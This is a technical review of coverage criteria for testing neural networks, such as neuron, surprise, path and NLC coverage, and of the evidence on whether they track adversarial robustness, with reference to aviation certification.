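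They also tested whether the criteria measure variety of content. They took a small sample of the original texts and made many slightly altered copies, until the set was as large as the original collection, and then made a second, larger set of copies. A criterion that measures variety should score the original collection highest, the larger set of copies next and the smaller set lowest. This held in 26 of 33 settings for classification tasks and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarization.

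Boundary coverage of BERT, for example, was 50% for the original texts, 42% for the larger set of copies and 32% for the smaller one. A suite with more tests but less variety scored lower, so coverage did not depend only on the number of inputs. Most of the failures came from neuron coverage at low thresholds and from NLC, a newer criterion based on how neurons in a layer vary together.

These findings support a modest but practical use of coverage. A low score compared with another suite for the same network can be a sign that the tests are too similar. If the images have labels, counting the labels is a simpler way to check the balance of classes. Coverage is more useful when labels are missing, or when the important differences lie within a class, such as the weather or lighting in a set of runway images. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which texts to label when people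 cannot label them all.

A single coverage score is harder to interpret. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centre line, and its standard test set gave 27.6% SS coverage and 62% multisection coverage with ten sections. Usman and colleagues took the generally low scores as a sign that the simulated images might not have tested the network enough. But when three networks that classify digits were tested on the same 10,000 images, their SS coverage was 5.8%, 10.6% and 44.2%, and the network with the highest coverage had the lowest accuracy. There is therefore no obvious threshold for deciding whether 27.6% is too low. Usman and colleagues ran their adversarial and poisoning experiments only on digits, so they did not test whether a runway test set with higher coverage would expose more errors in the aircraft's estimated position.

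## Does higher coverage go with a more robust network?

Even if coverage is a poor guide to individual errors, it could still be related to the robustness of the whole network. Researchers have claimed that coverage predicts robustness, meaning that if the same test set covers more of one network than of another, the first network should be harder to fool. Researchers have also claimed that coverage helps developers improve robustness, because retraining a network on tests that raise coverage should make it harder to fool.

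The two claims need separate evidence because running more tests does not change a network. A developer who doubles the size of a test suite may raise coverage from 40% to 60%, but the network's weights, and therefore its robustness, stay the same. The first claim can therefore only be about differences between networks, while the second depends on how retraining changes the weights.

### What a robustness score estimates

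One way to express robustness is as the smallest change to an input that gives a different answer. Suppose again that s₁, s₂ and s₃ in the toy network are the scores for three classes. For the input (0.15, 1) they are 4.05, 0.55 and 6.05, so the network predicts class 3, which leads class 1 by 2 points. The quickest way to shrink this lead is to raise x and lower y by the same amount. Changing both by 0.01 takes 0.25 off the lead, a rate of 25 points per unit, so the lead disappears when both have changed by

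2 / 25 = 0.08

The two classes tie at that point, (0.23, 0.92). The points where the top two classes tie form the network's decision boundary. The input is 0.08 from this boundary, measured by the larger of the changes to the two coordinates.

In a large network, the lead shrinks at different rates in different places, and finding the exact distance takes too much computation, so a score called CLEVER estimates it. The software samples many points around an image and records how steeply the lead falls at each. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest fall anywhere nearby. Dividing the lead by that rate gives a distance within which there should be no adversarial example. A higher score means a more robust network, but the score is an estimate, so an adversarial example could still lie within that distance.

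The global Lipschitz constant is a cruder measure that needs only the weights. It limits how much any output can change for a given change to any input. For a fully connected network, one adds up the absolute weights of each neuron, takes the largest total in each layer, and multiplies these totals together. The toy network's constant is 5 × 14 = 70. Two scores could each move by up to 70 times the change to the input, so the constant guarantees the 2-point lead only for changes below 2 / 140, or about 0.014. The true distance is more than five times as large. A lower constant suggests a more robust network, but the constant can greatly underestimate robustness at a particular input.

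### One hundred networks compared

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) used both scores to test the first claim in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 14 network designs on the MNIST digits, from the tiny LeNet-1 to ResNet-101, and 11 of them on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each of the 25 networks with FGSM, JSMA and CW, and retrained it separately for each attack on the original training data plus that attack's successful examples. This gave 75 more networks. The experiment took over 6,100 hours of GPU time, and the CLEVER score of a single large network could take 12 hours.

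For every network, they measured how much of it the standard test set covered, using neuron coverage, the five DeepGauge criteria and two measures of surprise. They compared the results with robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of networks:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

This form of the formula ignores ties. If the network with higher coverage were also the more robust one in every pair, τ would be 1.

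Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER on both datasets, between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 64% of pairs. On the digits, no other criterion correlated significantly with either robustness score. On the photographs, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and one of the surprise measures also correlated negatively with CLEVER. Strong activation coverage had the only positive correlation, which was weak.

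The negative results suggest that coverage was not useful for picking out the more robust networks, but they do not show that low coverage is a sign of robustness. Networks with different designs vary in many ways that could affect both coverage and CLEVER. The 100 networks also include four versions of each trained design, so they provide less independent evidence than 100 unrelated networks would. Dong and colleagues found that some of their correlations, mainly those involving attacks and gains in robustness, often had the opposite sign in the GoogLeNet family.

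The coverage criteria did correlate with one another, in two groups. Neuron, multisection and top-k coverage rose and fell together with both surprise measures, while boundary and strong activation coverage formed the second group. High neuron, multisection and top-k coverage is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The study left out sign-sign coverage and its relatives, which Dong and colleagues considered inapplicable to ResNet and GoogLeNet, so it doesn't show whether the closest analogue of MC/DC would correlate better with robustness.

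Dong and colleagues acknowledge that even popular robustness scores may not reflect robustness well. The conference version of their study, *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), describes another problem. The attack algorithms produce fractional pixel values, and some adversarial images no longer fool the network once software rounds those values to the whole numbers that image files use. This could affect the results that depend on adversarial examples, including those on retraining.

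### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. A network has no such lines, so developers usually add the failed inputs to the training data and retrain it, which can change all the weights. Dong and colleagues point out that the result may effectively be a new network, with no guarantee that it is more robust.

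Early results were encouraging. Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. The paper that introduced surprise coverage reported improvements of up to 77.5% on adversarial examples. But training on difficult examples can help a network regardless of how the developer found them. Crediting coverage for the gains requires evidence that examples that raise coverage more also help the network more.

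For their 75 retrained networks, Dong and colleagues compared the rise in coverage from adding adversarial images to the test set with the change in robustness scores after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion, except that on the photographs a larger rise in top-k coverage went with a smaller gain in CLEVER. However, the attacks were not designed to increase coverage, so the experiment did not test a method that deliberately uses it.

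Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, came closer to that with eight networks for recognizing digits, house numbers and photographs. Their procedure imitated a developer who keeps extending a test suite:

1. Generate a large pool of adversarial images for the original network.
2. Select the 250 images that raise coverage the most and add them to the training data.
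3. Repeat until the training data contain 2,500 new images, keeping each of the ten enlarged sets.
4. Train a network on each set and measure how well it withstands attacks.

Coverage rose as the sets grew, except where it had already reached 100%, as neuron coverage had at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. Robustness did not rise steadily from one network to the next, as it should have if coverage helped. Yan and colleagues calculated 132 correlations between 12 coverage settings and 11 measures of quality, such as how often attacks succeeded and how visible the changes were. None was stronger than 0.4, positive or negative.

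Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of generating tests. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, changes an image's brightness, contrast or blur, adds noise, or shifts and rotates the image, then uses coverage to decide which of the altered images to change further. PGD, the gradient attack, ignores coverage. A search guided by coverage could find adversarial examples, but effective adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage. The coverage-guided methods usually made larger, more visible changes than PGD. Yan and colleagues liken this to testing a program on inputs that its specification rules out, where a failure is not good evidence of a bug.

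They compared retraining on inputs from coverage-based methods with adversarial training, which trains the network to resist new attacks generated throughout training. Networks retrained on coverage-guided examples became more robust to the method that produced those examples, but PGD still fooled them. Networks trained against PGD resisted it but not the coverage-guided attacks.

The better choice therefore depends on which changes are likely in the network's inputs. For a camera on an aircraft, blur and changes in brightness are more likely than a pattern calculated from the network's gradients, so retraining on images with those changes could be worthwhile. But the benefit might come entirely from the blurred and darkened images themselves. Showing that coverage contributed would require a comparison with similar images chosen without using coverage.

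*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2022) repeated the study by Yan and colleagues and extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones at both uncovering defects and improving robustness.

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradient-based adversarial training does not repair the defects found by coverage-driven methods. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the coverage-driven tools' ability to alter images in ways that a gradient cannot follow. But the defects remained even when Yang and colleagues restricted the tools to changes that a gradient can follow, which casts doubt on that explanation. Either way, a developer who relies on PGD alone may miss real weaknesses, though this does not show that coverage is the best way to find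 them.

In the July 2023 revision of the study by Chen and colleagues, Ming Yan and colleagues (2020, revised 2023) report some conclusions more favourable to coverage. They found that structural criteria and others, such as surprise, complement each other. However, their conclusions are about how effective a test suite is, and a better test suite need not lead to a more robust network.

### The same retraining without coverage

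Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, made the comparison that isolates the effect of coverage. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds. They used about 10,000 images for training and set aside another 5,000 for finding failures.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered some of the reserved images with natural changes, such as lower contrast, mirroring and cropping, and others with an adversarial attack that makes the detector report people who are not there. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's precision on it fell to 60% or less of its precision on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. In most runs, the image also had to raise neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage or a combination of the last two. They then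 retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data.

This produced 20 retrained detectors, 16 with a coverage condition and four without. The table shows their average improvement relative to the original detector.

| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | With coverage condition | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural changes | Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
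| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial changes | Clean | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining improved the detectors substantially with or without the coverage condition. On adversarial images, the original detector's mean average precision, a score that penalizes both missed people and false detections, was 28.7%. After retraining on natural changes, it was about 46% with the condition and 47% without it. The condition gave a better result in only one of the six rows, by less than half a percentage point.

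These differences are too small to show that coverage did harm. The two detectors retrained on natural changes without a coverage condition improved by 58% and 69% on adversarial images, a much larger gap than those between the averages in the table. The coverage condition also excludes some bugs, so the detectors retrained with it may have had fewer new training images.

The large overall improvement may also have come partly from the extra scenes used in retraining. The bugs came from photographs the original detector had not seen in training, so the retrained detectors learned from more scenes as well as more kinds of change. Retraining on the same number of unaltered photographs would have shown how much the extra scenes contributed. The extra scenes do not affect the comparison between runs with and without coverage, since both used the reserved photographs.

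### Making coverage a goal of training

All of these methods first find new inputs and then retrain. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, instead built coverage into training. They tested the idea that attacks exploit parts of a network that training has left unused. If so, making the neurons use their full range during training should remove some of those weaknesses.

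Multisection coverage is unsuitable as a training goal because it changes in jumps when an output crosses from one section to the next, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Piat and colleagues therefore defined the coverage of a neuron as

coverage = −KL(uniform distribution over the neuron's range, distribution of its outputs)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Coverage is highest, at zero, when the neuron's outputs are spread evenly over its range. A smooth curve fitted to the outputs replaces the separate sections, so the user does not have to choose k. Training then minimizes

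error on the training data − ν × average coverage

where ν sets the importance of coverage. Piat and colleagues used ν = 100 and trained networks on house numbers (SVHN), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They compared this method with ordinary training, training on randomly noisy images and adversarial training. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly under a PGD attack.

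| Training method | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Random noise | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Ordinary, with coverage term | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with coverage term | 65% | 54% | 34% |

The coverage term roughly doubled accuracy under PGD and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most one percentage point. This is the best evidence for the second claim. Under CW, however, the term raised accuracy only on house numbers, from 27% to 35%, and left it at 9% and 14% on the other two datasets. Spreading out the neurons' outputs may have made the gradients less useful to PGD without moving the decision boundary much further from the images.

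Piat and colleagues also tried an attack that changes images only to raise coverage. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 82% to 81% and the coverage-trained network's from 81% to 58%. The same happened to a lesser degree on the other datasets. They write that coverage training slightly improved on ordinary training by all measures of adversarial robustness, but these figures contradict that.

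Adversarial training was far more effective. Adding coverage to it made it worse, and Piat and colleagues report that no value of ν made the combination better than adversarial training alone. In the combination, the attack that creates the training examples is designed to raise coverage as well as cause errors. This probably weakens the attack, since Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly found that attacks fooled networks less often as the weight on coverage increased. Piat and colleagues conclude that coverage can act as a regularizer, an extra term that steers training towards better-behaved weights, but is not a relevant measure of robustness.

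### Why the link can be missing

Neuron coverage records which activations occurred, while robustness depends on how close inputs lie to a decision boundary. In the toy network, the inputs (0.15, 1) and (0.24, 1) activate the same five neurons, so at a threshold of zero, a test suite containing only the first has the same coverage as one containing only the second. The network assigns both inputs to class 3, but the first is 0.08 from the boundary and the second is only 0.008 from it, so a change one-tenth as large can alter the second answer.

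An input can also cross the boundary without activating any new neuron, as the earlier step from (0.24, 1) to (0.26, 1) showed. This undermines the idea behind training for coverage, because an attack can succeed using only neurons that were active on thousands of training images.

Neuron coverage can also differ between two networks that behave identically. Suppose we double every weight into the toy network's first hidden layer and halve every weight out of it. The outputs of p, q and r double, but the second layer receives the same sums as before, so each input's answer and distance from the boundary stay the same. But for the three inputs used earlier, neuron coverage at a threshold of 1 rises from 67% to 100%, because p and r now pass the threshold.

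Scaling the outputs within each layer, as Pei and colleagues did, would remove the effect of this uniform doubling, but not of doubling the weights into a single neuron and halving those out of it. Multisection and boundary coverage avoid the problem because each neuron's training range scales with its outputs. Yet they performed little better in the comparisons, so arbitrary scale cannot be the main reason for the lack of a link between coverage and robustness.

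Yan and colleagues suggest a more general reason. When a test runs a new statement in a program, it exercises new functionality. But a network's behaviour changes continuously, and a neuron that becomes active may add only a small amount to the sums in the next layer. The network's output may depend on all the activations together, so a list of the neurons that have been active at some point leaves out most of the information that determines the output.

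## Can a different coverage criterion do better?

If a list of active neurons leaves out most of what determines a network's answer, a criterion that records more might be more useful. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020), Abrecht, Akila and colleagues argued from computer vision experiments that the existing metrics could not show that test data were sufficient. Researchers have tried replacements that measure how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training, trace the neurons behind a decision, or measure how a layer's outputs vary together. Other replacements divide up the space of inputs without reference to the network.

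### Distance from the training data

Surprise adequacy compares a new input with the whole training set. The software records the outputs of every neuron in a chosen layer for each training input. It measures how far the new input's outputs are from the recorded ones, and a larger distance means a more surprising input. The user sets an upper limit on surprise and divides the range below it into equal buckets. A limit of 2 and 1,000 buckets would make each bucket 0.002 wide. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that the tests hit.

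This reduces all the activations in a layer to one number. If a network has trained only on clear weather, a runway in fog and a runway in snow may be equally surprising. Both images then fall into the same bucket, so the second adds nothing to coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that surprise coverage rises more when inputs are unusual than when they are varied. On ResNet-50, 10,000 ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 filled 146 new buckets, while 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 photographs filled 307. A set of 1,000 photographs altered with the PGD attack, but without changing the network's answers, filled 463.

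Selecting strange inputs can still help to find errors. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl drew images in random order from a large pool and kept only those that raised coverage under a given criterion, up to 10,000. One digit-recognition network misclassified 26.6% of the images selected by surprise coverage, compared with 11.0% of randomly selected images. For a network that classifies photographs, the figures were 17.8% and 11.2%. The images were natural or corrupted, not adversarial. The advantage was inconsistent, and on a smaller photograph network surprise coverage did slightly worse than random selection.

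The calculation is also slow. The distance-based version compares each test with every training record. Yuan and colleagues report that it took more than 12 hours for a single test suite on ImageNet, which has a million training images.

### The neurons behind a decision

In a program, a path is the sequence of statements that one run executes. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed neuron path coverage, which applies this idea to neural networks. The method divides the winning class's score among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. In each layer, it selects the neurons with the largest positive contributions, in order, until their total exceeds a chosen fraction α of the score. The neurons selected in all the layers form the input's critical decision path.

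The toy network shows what this adds. Suppose again that s₁, s₂ and s₃ are class scores, and let α be 0.8.

- For the input (0.24, 1), class 3 wins with a score of 4.88, made up of 6.84 from r and −1.96 from p. The path runs through r.
- For (0.26, 1), class 1 wins with 4.82, made up of 4.08 from p and 0.74 from r. Neuron p supplies more than 80% of the score by itself, so the path runs through p.

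These two inputs have different critical paths, although neuron coverage at a threshold of zero and SS coverage could not distinguish them. But the paths differ because the network's answers differ, and they would differ in the same way if class 1 were the correct answer.

To calculate coverage, Xie and colleagues group the training inputs of each class into clusters with similar paths and merge each cluster into one typical path. They compare a new input's path with the typical paths of the class that the network predicted, one layer at a time:

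similarity = neurons in both paths / neurons in either path

They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m buckets, and the structure-based version of coverage is

SNPC = buckets hit / (classes × clusters per class × layers × m)

A second version compares the output values along the path instead of the list of neurons.

The paths contain the neurons that matter for an answer. Across five trained networks, at the settings Xie and colleagues chose, the critical neurons made up between 13% and 41% of a layer on average. Setting their outputs to zero changed at least 95.8% of the answers, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed at most 12.5%.

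The evidence about coverage itself is weaker. Xie and colleagues replaced up to 10% of a 1,000-image suite with images the network misclassified, some natural and some adversarial. Path coverage generally rose with the number of errors, and more steadily than the older criteria. But they rescaled each criterion's changes, as Usman and colleagues did, so the plots do not show how large the increases were.

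They also report that SNPC correlates strongly with how evenly the network's predictions on a suite are spread over the classes, with an average correlation of 0.87 for suites of 500 images. Much of this follows from SNPC's definition, because each class has its own buckets and an input can fill only those of the class the network predicts. If there are ten classes and the network predicts the same one for every input, the suite's SNPC cannot exceed 10%.

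The user has to choose α, the number of clusters, the number of buckets and the rule for merging paths. The method also works only for classifiers, so it could not measure test coverage for a network like TinyTaxiNet, which estimates a distance and an angle.

Causal coverage uses statistical independence tests to capture causal relationships between neurons, according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). SS coverage can misidentify these relationships. In the toy network, it attributed to p a switch that q had caused.

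### How the outputs of a layer vary together

Surprise and path coverage still divide a continuous quantity into buckets. Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion without buckets, NLC (for "neural coverage"), which measures how widely a layer's outputs spread over a test suite and how strongly they rise and fall together.

The spread of one neuron is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons i and j, the corresponding quantity is the covariance:

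cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean of i) × (output of j − mean of j)

It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons, all these values form a table of m rows and m columns, the covariance matrix. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by the size of the table and sums over the layers:

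layer score = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

NLC = sum of the layer scores

For the three inputs used earlier, (0.1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), the first hidden layer of the toy network has this covariance matrix:

| | p | q | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| q | −0.31 | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| r | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

The absolute values add up to 2.70, and dividing by 9 gives a layer score of 0.3. The second hidden layer scores 8.3, so NLC is 8.6.

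Yuan and colleagues derived the criterion from eight requirements. A coverage criterion for networks should

1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely
2. capture correlations between neurons
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed
4. take account of how densely the outputs cluster
5. be able to use information from the training data
6. allow calculation with matrices, which graphics processors do quickly
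7. be cheap to update when a new test arrives
8. need no settings from the user

They compared NLC with 12 earlier criteria and concluded that only NLC met all eight requirements. They wrote the requirements to motivate NLC's design, so the comparison is not independent evidence for it. But several address real problems. The eighth, for example, would remove the arbitrary choice of a threshold.

Their main experiment tested whether coverage reflects how varied a test suite is. They assumed that a full test set is more varied than noisy copies of 100 of its images, and that a larger set of copies is more varied than a smaller one. The table shows how much each set raised ResNet-50's coverage above the level its training data had reached.

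| Images added | k-multisection, k = 100 | Neuron boundary | NLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 different photographs | 8.5% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 28.4% | 4.9% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 27.0% | 1.8% | 0.05 |

NLC ranked the sets in the expected order here and for all the other classifiers in the study, including one for film reviews. Most of the older criteria gave the highest score to the largest set of copies. NLC did less well on the language models that Ren and colleagues tested.

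Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide a search for errors. The search blurred, rotated or restyled images and kept a change if it raised the score. On ResNet-50, the search found more errors with NLC than with any other criterion or with random changes. Kim and colleagues, who criticize most of the other evidence, consider this part of the study well designed.

### When more testing lowers the score

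Kim and colleagues devote their paper to NLC. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise adequacy, one of the criteria NLC was supposed to improve on, but the paper's main objection to NLC is arithmetic that anyone can check.

Suppose that two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron. The mean is 0, and the variance is

(100 + 100) / 2 = 100

Two further tests produce +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance is now

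(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, but its score is 37.5% lower. Variance measures how far outputs typically lie from the mean, so adding ordinary tests with outputs near the mean reduces it. A developer could raise the score by deleting those tests.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall, so they proposed updating the score only when a new test increases it and discarding the test otherwise. The score then can't fall during a test run, but it depends on the order of the tests. For example, four tests might give a neuron the values +10, −10, +5 and −5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100, and the software discards the other two tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to only 62.5.

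Kim and colleagues measured this effect by running the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders. For CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. For ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These are the largest differences among 20 runs, so two runs would usually differ by less. Two laboratories could still report different coverage for the same network and images. Fixing the order in advance would make the score repeatable, but the order would be arbitrary, and a developer could look for a favourable one.

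NLC also has no upper limit, so a score of 8.6 for the toy network does not show how much testing is left, whereas MC/DC shows a developer how many conditions remain untested. Comparing scores across networks does not help either, because the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs raised NLC by 1.03 on ResNet-50 and by 404 on VGG16.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that when a score stops rising, it is a sign that the tests have nearly exhausted the network's behaviour. Developers could use this to decide when to stop testing, but the result depends on which tests they try. The score for a suite of sunny runway images would probably level off too, and a developer could not tell from this that snow was missing.

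NLC also depends on the scale of a neuron's outputs. Doubling some of the toy network's weights and halving others changed its neuron coverage but none of its answers. The same change quadruples the first layer's variances and covariances, which raises NLC from 8.6 to 9.5. Repeating it could raise the score without limit, with no new tests.

Differences in scale also let one layer dominate the score. The second hidden layer accounts for about 97% of the toy network's score, and Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% in every network they tested. NLC therefore mostly measures one layer, although it is meant to combine information from all of them. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, but one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, with no overall winner.

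Adding up absolute values also loses information within a layer. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons, and every neuron has a variance of 4 in both. In one matrix, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, each with a covariance of 1. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC cannot distinguish them.

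They suggest using the determinant instead, a number that reflects the volume the outputs occupy. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. But the determinant takes longer to calculate for large layers, and they acknowledge it would not solve the main problems. A single neuron whose output never changes also makes the determinant zero for the whole layer, and TinyTaxiNet has many such neurons.

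### Disputed rankings

Kim and colleagues also question the orderings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. They argue that noisy copies of 100 photographs may produce varied responses in the network, even if a person would call the copies duplicates. As evidence, they compared histograms of neuron outputs. Copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs produced nearly the same average histogram as the full CIFAR-10 test set, while copies of 100 similar photographs did not.

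This shows that the ranking depends on how one defines variety, but not that the copies would test as much. A hundred random photographs can match the average activity of 10,000 and still leave out most of the scenes. The original assumption is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether the tests include a particular situation.

Their criticism of the experiments on errors is stronger. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. But a suite of rare cases can find many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested, just as a test that crashes ordinary software may run only a few lines of code.

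Yuan and colleagues also assumed that 1,000 altered images with unchanged answers should score lower than the 10,000 ordinary ones, but only NLC consistently scored them lower. Kim and colleagues tested such images on 101 mutants, versions of a network with deliberate mistakes of the kind developers make. The altered images detected 46 mutants and the ordinary test set 44. That difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria on real faults, but note that no comprehensive collection of them exists yet.

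### What a usable score requires

The dispute over NLC makes explicit what code coverage provides without anyone having to ask for it. If a regulator is to rely on a coverage figure f, it needs at least the following:

- **It never falls when tests are added.** If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(Y) ≥ f(X). Otherwise a developer could improve the figure by removing tests.
- **It does not depend on the order of the tests.** Otherwise nobody could reproduce the figure from the test suite alone.
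- **It has a known maximum.** Otherwise nobody could set a target or work out how much remains.

A criterion meets all three conditions if it counts the items on a fixed list that at least one test covers. A new test can add items to the covered set but cannot remove any, the order of the tests does not change the set, and the set cannot be larger than the list. The same reasoning applies to SS coverage, which counts items that two tests cover together.

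| Criterion | Can fall when tests are added | Depends on order | Known maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron, multisection, boundary and SS coverage | No | No | 100% |
| Top-k patterns | No | No | None of practical use |
| Surprise coverage | No | No | 100%, below the user's limit |
| Structure-based path coverage | No | No | 100% |
| NLC as defined | Yes | No | None |
| NLC updated only on increases | No, in a single run | Yes | None |

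A known maximum may still be out of reach, as it was for boundary coverage of the toy network.

The conditions are also far too weak to make a criterion useful. Code coverage of a network's inference loop meets all of them, and one input is usually enough for full coverage. Neuron coverage meets them by treating an output just above the threshold and one a thousand times larger as the same. Multisection coverage is finer, but it still treats all outputs within a section as the same. In the earlier example, neuron p had sections 0.75 wide, so a change from 0.74 to 0.76 counted as new behaviour but one from 0.01 to 0.74 did not.

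Kim and colleagues trace the conflict to two of the eight requirements, that a criterion describe continuous outputs precisely and that it have no settings. A percentage needs a list of items, and making a list from continuous outputs means choosing where to divide them. They think a continuous measure based on volume might avoid falling scores and dependence on order. For one neuron, such a measure could be the distance between its lowest and highest outputs. In their example, outputs of +10 and −10 would give 20, and adding +5 and −5 would leave it at 20, regardless of order. But the measure would ignore everything between the extremes, and calculating the equivalent volume for a layer with thousands of neurons would take a great deal of computation.

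### Coverage of the inputs

Byun and colleagues measure coverage without using the network's structure, partly because structural scores depend on design choices unrelated to the tests. A sigmoid neuron always has a positive output, so a single input gives a network of sigmoid neurons nearly 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. A tanh neuron can have a negative output, so an equally accurate tanh network would score much lower on the same input.

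Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, divides up the space of possible images. Individual pixels allow far too many combinations, so they first train a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into d numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. They then divide the range of each number into k sections that contain equal shares of the training data. Every combination of sections is one region, and

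coverage = regions that contain at least one test / kᵈ

This score never falls when a developer adds tests, does not depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%. An empty region is also easier to interpret than an inactive neuron. In a demonstration with two numbers, each with its range divided into ten sections, Byun and colleagues left the digits 2 and 6 out of a small test suite, which covered 34 of the 100 regions. The autoencoder can turn a point in an empty region back into an image, and some of these images showed a 2 or a 6, so a tester could see what was missing.

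Full coverage is unrealistic at the settings used in the experiments. Dividing the range of each of the seven numbers into six sections gives 279,936 regions, so 10,000 tests can cover at most 3.6% of them. Some regions may also contain no realistic image.

The results of the selection experiment varied widely. The table shows the share of failures among the images selected for three versions of one design, ResNet-32. Byun and colleagues also tried sorting the pool by the network's uncertainty about its answers, which requires no coverage measurement.

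| How images were selected | Digits | Photographs | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 11.0% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| Manifold coverage | 7.6% | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Most uncertain first | 40.9% | 43.3% | 55.7% |
| Most uncertain first, with manifold coverage | 28.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

Manifold coverage more than doubled the share of failures for steering, where the images came from different driving conditions than the training data. It was no better than random selection for photographs and worse for digits. Uncertainty worked better than manifold coverage in all three cases, and adding a coverage condition reduced the number of failures found. But uncertainty does not measure how thorough a finished test suite is, and it misses errors that the network makes confidently.

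Byun and colleagues also measured how closely the distribution of correct answers in each suite matched that of the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For steering, manifold coverage raised this score from about 0.64 to between 0.76 and 0.81. For digits and photographs, it hardly improved on random suites, which already scored at least 0.976, although they claim a general advantage over random selection.

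The criterion depends on how well the autoencoder has learned what matters in an image. If it encodes images of a runway with and without a thin layer of ice as nearly the same numbers, both fall into one region, and the criterion doesn't reveal when the tests include only one of them. The autoencoders had 13 to 38 million parameters, while none of the networks under test had more than a million. An authority would therefore have to trust a second, larger network to accept the coverage of the first.

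Input coverage also gives the same score for every network tested on the same images, including one with random weights. It can show that the tests lack snow, but not that a network has learned something its developers never intended. Structural coverage is used to find that kind of surplus behaviour in code. Byun and colleagues therefore propose input coverage as a complement to structural measures. A developer who already knows which conditions matter could define the regions directly, by weather, lighting or runway markings, which is closer to what regulators mean by covering an operational design domain.

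## What do aviation regulators and standards ask for?

Aviation authorities have so far focused on covering the conditions in which a network will work rather than its neurons. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, which gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or acts under their supervision. None of its objectives for training and verifying a network mentions neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage or any other measure of a network's structure. EASA neither requires these measures nor rules them out.

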